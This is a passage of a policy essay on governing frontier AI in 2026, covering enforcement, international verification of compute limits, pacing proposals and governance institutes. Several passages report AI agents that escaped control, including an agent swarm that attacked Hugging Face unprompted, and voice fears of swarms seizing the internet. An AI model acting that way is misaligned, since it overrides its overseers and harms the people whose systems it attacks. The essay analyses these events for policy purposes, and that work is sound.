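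Khan's answer is to make the agency follow the ordinary procedure for binding rules, publishing a draft, taking comments from anyone and giving reasons for its decision. This takes time, but a company would have to make its case where rivals and critics could answer it. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

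Having several enforcers also helps. If a captured federal agency and a state attorney general each independently had a 40 percent chance of ignoring a serious breach, the chance that both would ignore it would be only 16 percent. California's attorney general negotiated OpenAI's restructuring with the company in 2025 and sued it a year later, so a working relationship evidently didn't prevent enforcement. Having several enforcers does duplicate some work and occasionally produces conflicting rules.

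Delay is harder to fix. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not defined a reportable incident. An AI agency that took as long to define a "critical safety incident" would be writing rules for models no longer in use. Congress could begin with published frameworks and reports on models, which Khan considers the easiest to set up because templates already exist. It could then add mandatory tests one area at a time, starting where the methods are most mature.

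Setting a deadline also means deciding what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer can release the model anyway, the public bears the risk. If the developer must wait, it loses money, and an understaffed agency could impose a pause by accident. One compromise would be to let the agency extend the deadline once, and only if early results gave it a specific reason for concern. Charging large developers for the tests would give the agency the money to finish on time.

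Small developers have a reasonable complaint about who writes the rules. Nolan reports that some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", since the voluntary review seemed to leave out open-weight models. Leaving them out also spares those developers a review, and it exempts the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials most.

Existing laws deal with the cost mainly by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does through its revenue threshold. Khan still sees a "tollbooth" at the point where a growing company enters the frontier tier, and argues that the tollbooth's effect depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays.

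Although revenue is a good measure of what a company can afford, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is. SB 53 would not require a small company to have a framework, even if the company had trained a model that could help with a biological attack. Legislators could require a test of any model with dangerous enough capabilities, whatever the developer's size, and have the government pay for it when the developer is small.

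## Can commitments hold across borders?

California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, and the European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the European market. Neither can do much about a laboratory in Beijing that trains a model for its own use or sells it elsewhere. If a national law slows American developers but not Chinese ones, the Americans' competitive position worsens over time, and the case for repealing the law gets stronger.

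A country can require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and guard model weights against theft without waiting for other countries to do the same. Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers slow a developer only a little, and guarding weights makes it harder for foreign rivals to catch up. Commitments to delay or slow development are much harder to keep if foreign rivals don't make them too.

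### How long could one country slow down by itself?

Whether a country can bind its own developers before others do the same depends on the size of its lead and on how much its rivals learn from it. The AI Futures Project favours an international agreement, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the group, suggest that it may be good to start with American rules. They argue that these would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal.

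Suppose American developers are three months ahead, roughly Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in December 2026, and a law halves their speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in six months. If half of their progress comes from copying American work, they slow to 75 percent of full speed and catching up takes a year. Nobody knows the real share, but it probably isn't zero, so the American lead should last somewhat longer under a national slowdown than a simple comparison of speeds implies.

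Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, protected by American export controls on chips, although Chinese developers' models are not far behind in intelligence. Keeping the controls would let American developers slow down for longer before losing their lead. It might also make China less willing to negotiate, since the United States would be asking China for restraint while trying to deny it chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls and negotiate. These aims conflict less if the United States might eventually offer China access to chips in return for inspections.

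### The bodies that exist

Government testers already work together across borders. In 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.

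The network's main output is a series of joint tests. Several institutes first ran the same evaluations on one of Meta's Llama models and compared their results. In later rounds they tested models in ten languages, and then whether AI agents would leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Much of the work was about how to test, because two institutes that word or score a question differently can reach different conclusions about the same model. An international limit on dangerous capabilities would need measurements that both sides accept, so this work is useful preparation. But the network has no inspectors and can't make a developer hand over a model.

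The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts wrote each of the full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by around 30 countries, including China. The writers assess risks and safeguards without recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to take part. Even so, the United States declined to endorse the second edition. The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member scientific panel over American objections.

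The United States and China began a more direct dialogue on AI in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold a round of talks in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents.

Such a channel could help in a case like OpenAI's escaped agents. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think it was deliberate, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks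 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

None of these arrangements limits what a developer may build. The companies' own promises at Seoul also apply across borders, but no international body enforces them.

### What new bodies might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, sorts proposals by function and has become a common starting point. Google DeepMind published a summary of it.

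| Function | Proposed body | Existing example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the scientific facts | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Science moves faster than consensus, and governments may interfere |
| Set standards and check compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Leading states may refuse to join |
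| Do safety research together | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Researchers need access to models that companies keep secret |
| Develop AI and share access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, a public-private alliance that supplies vaccines | Sharing the technology can spread its dangers |

The first of these bodies largely exists already, in the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel. A research project would make safety easier for everyone, but a company could use its findings and keep racing. A project to develop AI and share it could reduce a poorer country's need to build its own. It would do less to reduce competition between the two leading countries, unless both joined and stopped competing outside it.

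Only the standards body would deal directly with broken promises. One version would audit governments and leave companies to their own regulators, as the aviation organisation does. It could work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum rules for frontier developers.
2. Each national regulator applies them to the developers in its territory.
3. The international body checks whether the regulator is doing its job.
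4. Members restrict trade with a country that fails.

International auditors would spend most of their time with regulators, so they would see fewer company secrets. But a government determined to help its own developer cheat can also produce convincing regulatory files.

Haydn Belfield proposes four institutions, one of which would restrict trade, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Domestic regulators would oversee training runs that use large amounts of computing power. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified regulator from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would run a joint public-private project to train frontier models.

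Belfield's first three institutions work well together because the agreement on chips gives the agency a penalty it can threaten. That threat should work against a country that wants to build data centres and has to import everything in them. It would work much less well against China, which makes some of its own chips and has already coped with American export controls for years. Better chips might still attract China as a reward, but each one would also make it a stronger competitor if the agreement later collapsed.

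The joint project is more of a gamble. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single state or by big technology companies, and it would reduce the number of Western developers racing each other. But outsiders would see one enormous American-led project, and China seems at least as likely to respond by speeding up as by slowing down and negotiating.

### How nuclear inspections work

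The IAEA is the most popular model for an AI inspectorate, partly because its inspectors enter other countries' facilities. Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency checks their compliance in several steps.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the operators' accounts with what is there. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples.
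3. Seals and cameras record whether anyone moves material between visits.
4. If the state has accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit places outside the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of secret work.
5. If the state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

The agency aims to detect when a state diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly enough for one bomb. If the material could go straight into a weapon, the agency tries to detect the diversion within about a month.

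Nuclear inspections have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites, and the agency discovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The additional protocol was a response to that failure. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other countries could see what it was doing, but it went ahead anyway. An AI inspectorate could likewise miss a breach, or report one that nobody punishes.

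### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains why the nuclear comparison is attractive. Inspectors can monitor an ingredient that a dangerous technology requires, such as uranium. For AI, that ingredient would be advanced chips, which few companies can make and frontier developers buy in huge numbers.

But a thief or a cheating government can copy a trained model's weights onto ordinary storage drives, which is impossible with uranium or plutonium. Once a forbidden model exists, inspectors can never be sure they have found every copy, so they have to catch it before or during training.

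Better algorithms also steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. If the computing requirement halves every eight months, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 1,250 in two years. A treaty that limits computing power would therefore become weaker every year unless its members kept lowering the limit.

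A chip's presence also reveals little about its use, since the same chip can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defence think tank, thinks this undermines the whole approach. NIPP (2026) doubts that regulation would do much to moderate the rivalry between the two countries, and in another article NIPP calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and thinks the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to an agreement that only counts chips, but a weaker one to an agreement that checks how they are used.

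Another difference, a political one, is that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects them less thoroughly than the rest. In AI, the countries with the most to inspect are the United States and China, which more closely resemble the nuclear powers than the states that gave up nuclear weapons. A better precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished their intermediate-range missiles. It let each side station inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. Embedding evaluators with a developer would be quite similar, although an AI model, unlike a missile, can leave the site electronically.

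*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) likewise concludes that traditional arms control suits artificial general intelligence poorly. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### What could an inspector check?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Combining several weak checks can make verification strong, since a cheater has to defeat them all. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

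#### Checking how chips are used

Yonadav Shavit described one way to check large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs. Inspectors then choose chips at random, see whether the stored fingerprints match the record, and repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the record is genuine.

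With random selection, inspectors need to check fairly few chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the chips involved (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would have no chance of picking one if those 10,000 chips were instead in a building that the country never declared.

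#### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A hardware-enabled guarantee would enforce a rule inside the machine. For example, a tamper-resistant processor attached to the chip could block it from joining a large training run without a digital licence from both parties to an agreement. The parties could update the rule later if its limits went out of date. Inspectors would also learn less about a company's secrets, because the device would only have to report whether the work was allowed.

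A device built into chips to enforce a country's commitments would sit in a building that country owns, and would have to withstand engineers who could spend years trying to open it. Each side would also worry that the other had built in a switch that could shut down its economy. Older chips without the device would remain in use for years.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | How a cheater might evade it |
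|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales records | Usable now for large sites | Spread chips among small sites, smuggle them or make them at home |
| Inspectors, staff interviews and whistleblowers | Usable once governments agree on access | Keep the secret team away from declared sites, or threaten staff |
| Checks on a chip's location | Available for some chips | Use chips without the feature |
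| Fingerprints and repeated training | Research stage | Train on undeclared chips |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Not ready for use between rival states | Break the tamper protection or use older chips |

#### How much could a cheater hide?

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that rate. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290 days. It would use perhaps 14 megawatts, so it would be far easier to disguise than the gigawatt sites leading developers are building.

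It wouldn't necessarily win a race. If progress depends on the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, a cheater with 1 percent of its rival's chips moves at 10 percent of its rival's full speed. Against rivals that have agreed to go at half speed, it falls further behind. Against rivals that have stopped completely, it gains slowly, and needs 30 months to erase a three-month lead. So a moderate slowdown is much easier to verify than a halt, because inspectors can afford to miss a small cluster. (Stolen weights or a major new algorithm could change this.)

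*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a halt would require. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. The agreement would also prohibit research that could make the limits easy to evade.

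This is consistent if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. But 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers, and enforcing limits on research means monitoring people as well as machines. A government would accept that only if it were very frightened and believed its rival was equally frightened.

### The campaign for pacing in 2026

Pressure for an international slowdown came unusually quickly from inside the companies that would have to slow down. The signatories of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), though the statement did not demand one. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

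That month OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. By early September Pachocki had gone further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

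#### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei says he changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents cooperated fanatically on something nobody had asked them to do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

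He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers would have had only weak models to study. Current models show many of the faults that matter, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan runs from embedded evaluators to coordination with authoritarian governments, but he doesn't insist on that order.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the call as gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. Four days after the essay, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president in *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026).

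In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that this law is meant to include the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one.

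Such a wait takes up less of a country's lead than its length suggests, because developers keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the one before. Developers that wait 90 days to use each new model would lose 18 days of progress each time (90 × 0.2). A country with a 93-day lead could wait about five times before a rival that never waited caught up. If new models sped up research much more, the lead would disappear much sooner, and the wait would also matter more for safety.

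#### The AI Futures Project

In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Under its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries would coordinate before imposing serious domestic regulation. In early August, about a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, Lifland and colleagues tentatively proposed domestic measures that could later expand into international ones.

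A government would still have to choose a rule, such as limiting computing power, imposing waiting periods, or capping assessed risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, so supporters can promise benefits that no mechanism would deliver.

Under a cap on assessed risk, experts would estimate the chance that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, and the developer could proceed only while the estimate stayed below a legal maximum. To keep the total risk from five developers below 1 percent a year, the government could allow each about 0.2 percent. Unlike a limit on computing power, this cap would let a developer with better safeguards move faster than a careless one.

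A cap on risk is hard to apply because experts can disagree widely about how risky a model is. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 2 percent, the same model could be well within the limit by the first estimate and ten times over it by the second. A domestic regulator could settle this by appointing a panel and accepting its median estimate. Rival governments would find it much harder, since neither could check the other's estimates without deep access to its most secret models. Caps on risk therefore look better suited to domestic law, and limits on computing power or training time look better suited to a treaty.

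### What China says it wants

China publicly favours international AI rules more than its reputation in Washington suggests. It signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in 2023. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of the same year, it called for keeping AI under human control, but also objected to exclusive blocs and to using technological monopolies to hold back other countries. In July 2025 the government published a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

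Xi said again in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words.

None of these statements includes a promise to slow down. China asks for a say in the rules and wider access to the technology. An American plan to pace AI development that keeps the export controls offers it neither. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) identifies fundamental differences in the two countries' priorities and increasingly intense competition between their industries. But China's government places a high value on control, so it has its own reasons to fear a model that nobody controls.

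### Would China comply, and should anyone wait?

NIPP argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and has used its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. On this view, an AI agreement would bind the United States, where courts enforce treaties, but not China.

That history is a good reason to distrust a promise without inspections, but it is less relevant to an agreement that the United States could leave as soon as it detected cheating. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed, China secretly returns to full speed, and inspectors need four months to notice. China gains two months of progress (4 × 0.5). If the United States began three months ahead, it is still ahead when it finds out and can return to full speed itself. Under a complete halt, the same delay would let China gain four months and take the lead.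 The United States therefore needs a large enough lead and fast enough detection, but very little trust. China, starting from behind, would have less protection against American cheating and might reasonably ask for stricter inspections of American sites.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made a modest case for talks before the September summit. It didn't expect a treaty, but thought the United States and China should share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. Talks take little effort and may reveal whether China is interested, but they could also give both governments an excuse to postpone anything more difficult.

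Delay is the more serious danger for domestic policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate and nearly two more to come into force, whereas Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months. A company that promises to slow down only if China does could go a decade without slowing down and still keep its promise. A government can avoid this by requiring audits, security measures and incident reports immediately, and making only its limit on the pace of AI development depend on what China does. It could announce in advance when that limit would loosen, for example if Chinese models come within one month of American ones on agreed tests. Developers would then have to show that Chinese rivals were catching up before citing them as a reason not to slow down.

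Karpf raises a different worry, about who is proposing the slowdown. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it, and Karpf thinks the public should stop entrusting him with so much power, even if his concern is genuine. An international limit could protect the leading developer for longer than a domestic one, because a treaty is harder to repeal. That risk is a reason for governments to negotiate the limit and for outside inspectors to enforce it. It is a weak reason to continue at full speed, because that also benefits whoever is ahead.

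Governments can quickly change their positions on AI safety. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Nineteen months later, his administration agreed to discuss AI's risks with China. It could reverse itself just as quickly, so supporters of an agreement have good reason to finish the verification tools while both governments are still talking.

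## What do policy institutes and fellowship programmes contribute?

Policy institutes, which research and promote public policy, do much of the drafting of limits on AI development for governments to agree to, and some of the checking that developers keep to them. Checking requires expertise, and fellowship programmes train people whom regulators, auditors and safety teams later hire. Neither institutes nor fellowship programmes can fine a developer or demand its documents, so they rely on others with more power to use their work.

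### Drafting promises and watching them change

Frontier safety frameworks began partly as a non-profit's idea. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the proposal that developers announce their tripwires and safeguards in advance, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and California law has required one from every large developer since January 2026.

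Policy researchers shaped other parts of California's law too. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and sought advice from a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, and state senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 in response. The final law has rules on transparency and whistleblowers but doesn't require outside audits, which would have been a bigger burden on developers.

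Clear drafting can partly substitute for inspection. In the earlier example of a $2 billion pause, outsiders who noticed what the developer did had a 40 percent chance of agreeing that it was a breach. A clearer draft that raised this to 80 percent would halve the loss needed to deter the breach, from $10 billion to $5 billion. A developer that wants flexibility will resist the clearer wording because outsiders would be more likely to agree that it had broken its commitment.

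Anyone can monitor published promises. In March 2025 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, noticed that Anthropic had removed its commitments to the Biden White House from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The Future of Life Institute also compared old and new texts for its AI Safety Index and found that four developers had weakened their pledges to pause. Noticing that a developer has weakened a commitment doesn't reverse the change, though. Critics objected at once when Anthropic announced such a change in February 2026, but the company kept its new policy.

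### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the ten Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks with participants. It published them on 4 December (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

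1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Developers at the frontier should be prudent.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those with power over AI should be accountable for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. Societies should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
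9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. It can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

Nobody appears to have formally signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* relays a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only "participants" from these companies and Amazon who contributed to the text. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that there is no list of signatories. A company could therefore later say that its employees joined a discussion without committing it to anything. That would be harder for OpenAI, because George Osborne, who runs its work with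 governments, publicly welcomed the principles on its behalf.

The principles don't bind anyone to a particular action. A developer that waits 90 days before using a new model and one that doesn't wait at all can both call themselves prudent. The full text is somewhat more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relays Politico's account of the "practical implications" attached to each principle. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. An outsider could check whether this happens, but hospitals, courts and schools would do most of the work, and frontier AI developers would do little of it.

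Keeping the talks confidential probably made it easier for rivals to attend and speak frankly, but it also prevents voters and legislators from knowing which company asked for which phrase to be softened. The King acknowledged that there was disagreement, but the published principles don't show where.

The Dumfries House Principles could still serve as a first draft of a global agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify one on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Negotiators could start from the principle on human accountability and add a test, a deadline and a penalty. The safety frameworks gained legal force in a similar way, but they needed much less work because they already contained procedures that a legislature could tell companies to follow.

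### A research institute for AI governance

Scott Wallsten, president of the Washington think tank Technology Policy Institute, argues in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) that governments are drafting rules before anyone understands the problem well enough. He points out that "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, from aligning a model's goals to designing regulators, so people at summits misunderstand each other.

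His remedy is an independent institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. It would cost $11.62 million a year, of which $4.8 million would pay for research and most of the rest for administration, buildings and meetings. Its scholars would assess every year whether safety frameworks actually constrain developers, maintain formal models of competition, and investigate what happened when governance failed. They could, for instance, look for evidence on whether developers respond to a rival's restraint, which is where Tan's model of the race differs most from Fudenberg and Koh's.

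Wallsten thinks that the existing kinds of organisation each have a weakness that disqualifies them.

| Kind of body | Weakness | Wallsten's example |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | New leaders can change its mission | The US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| University centre | The university can close it | The Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024 |
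| Industry-funded forum | It drifts towards consensus | The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded |
| Institute with one main donor | It depends on that donor's support | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) |

Wallsten's example of the government agency is weaker than he suggests. After it was renamed, CAISI found serious flaws in an OpenAI product, and its British counterpart, which he also counts as degraded, got deep access to frontier models in 2026. His worry about universities has better support. GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute but became independent in 2021, so it survived when Oxford closed the institute.

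Unlike an evaluation lab, the proposed institute could criticise developers without risking its access to their models, because it would not need any. Developers abandoned their pause commitments by publicly rewriting their safety policies, and the institute would be well placed to analyse such rewrites. It could not discover that a company was secretly ignoring its current policy.

#### Paying for independence

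Developers could pay for the institute without controlling it. Wallsten suggests a permanent endowment of $250 million, which would yield $12.5 million a year at a 5 percent draw. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back. Meta similarly put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. The trust protected the board's money, but the board mostly rules on individual posts. Financial independence therefore doesn't ensure that an institute will work on questions that trouble powerful people.

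Raising the money may be hard. The closest precedent Wallsten gives is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent centre for research on complex systems. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment, and forty years later it still often runs deficits. A $50 million endowment would give the new institute only $2.5 million a year, about a fifth of its budget.

Wallsten takes seriously the argument that governments should adapt institutions that already work, such as aviation regulators. He also admits that AI may be too diffuse a problem for this kind of research to solve, but he considers $12 million a year a small price for finding out whether it can. If the work had not informed any decisions after five years, he would redesign the institute or close it.

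Time seems a more serious objection than cost. Wallsten expects three or four scholars in the first year and the main concepts by the fourth or fifth. If the institute opened in 2027, those concepts would be ready around 2031, whereas Amodei is worried about what AI agents could do within a year. But an existing organisation could start the annual assessment of safety frameworks now, without waiting for a new theory of AI governance.

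### What experts contributed to nuclear arms control

Wallsten takes as a model the RAND Corporation, which became an independent non-profit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, its researchers and their associates developed ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. Negotiators could then ask whether a weapon threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, which was more useful than asking whether the weapon was dangerous.

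Wallsten credits these concepts with making nuclear governance possible, but concedes that they might have emerged without RAND. He also faults RAND's analysts for tending to assume that people behave rationally, which contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam, and its game theory for dealing mostly with two players. Interactions among several AI developers and governments are harder to analyse.

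The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, whereas RAND worked for one side. The conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Participants attended as private individuals, so they could discuss an idea without committing their governments to it.

#### Sealed boxes and missile defences

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would need few visits. In December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three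 such stations and two or three inspections a year.

The Americans wanted more inspections, and the talks on a complete ban failed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where verification was hardest. The scientists' idea had reached the top of the American and Soviet governments within three months, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections.

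Pugwash may have had more influence on missile defence. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would accelerate the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Soviet participants were sceptical at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier still argued in favour of missile defences to President Johnson. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

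The political scientists Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), and Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), both give networks of experts part of the credit for the US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences. Their evidence comes from memoirs, archives and interviews, which can show how an idea spread but not whether the treaty would have failed without it. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, so both governments had other reasons to limit them.

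#### A private group that installed the monitors

In 1986, the Reagan administration doubted that anyone could adequately verify a nuclear test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that year, and within months American scientists were running seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its soil, a year before it agreed to let in American inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The group could not make either government sign a ban, and the United States continued testing until 1992.

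AI already has meetings like Pugwash. The Ditchley Foundation helped convene leading AI researchers, including Chinese participants, before the Bletchley summit in 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. An equivalent of the 1986 project would be more useful now. A non-profit could try out the proposed checks on AI chips at one American and one Chinese data centre, so that governments could base their arguments on results rather than guesses. It would need both governments' permission, as the seismologists did.

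### Fellowship programmes

All of this work requires people who understand both the technology and the institutions. Fellowships are a common way into the field because few universities teach how to audit a frontier developer.

| Type | Programme | What fellows do | Size | What the outcome data show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | MATS | Research with an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks | Over 700 alumni since 2021 | 79% work in AI safety and security |
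| Government placement | Horizon | Work in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks for up to two years | Dozens of fellows since 2022 | Placements |
| Government placement | TechCongress | Advise a member of Congress or a committee, usually for about a year | More than 100 fellows since 2016 | Placements |
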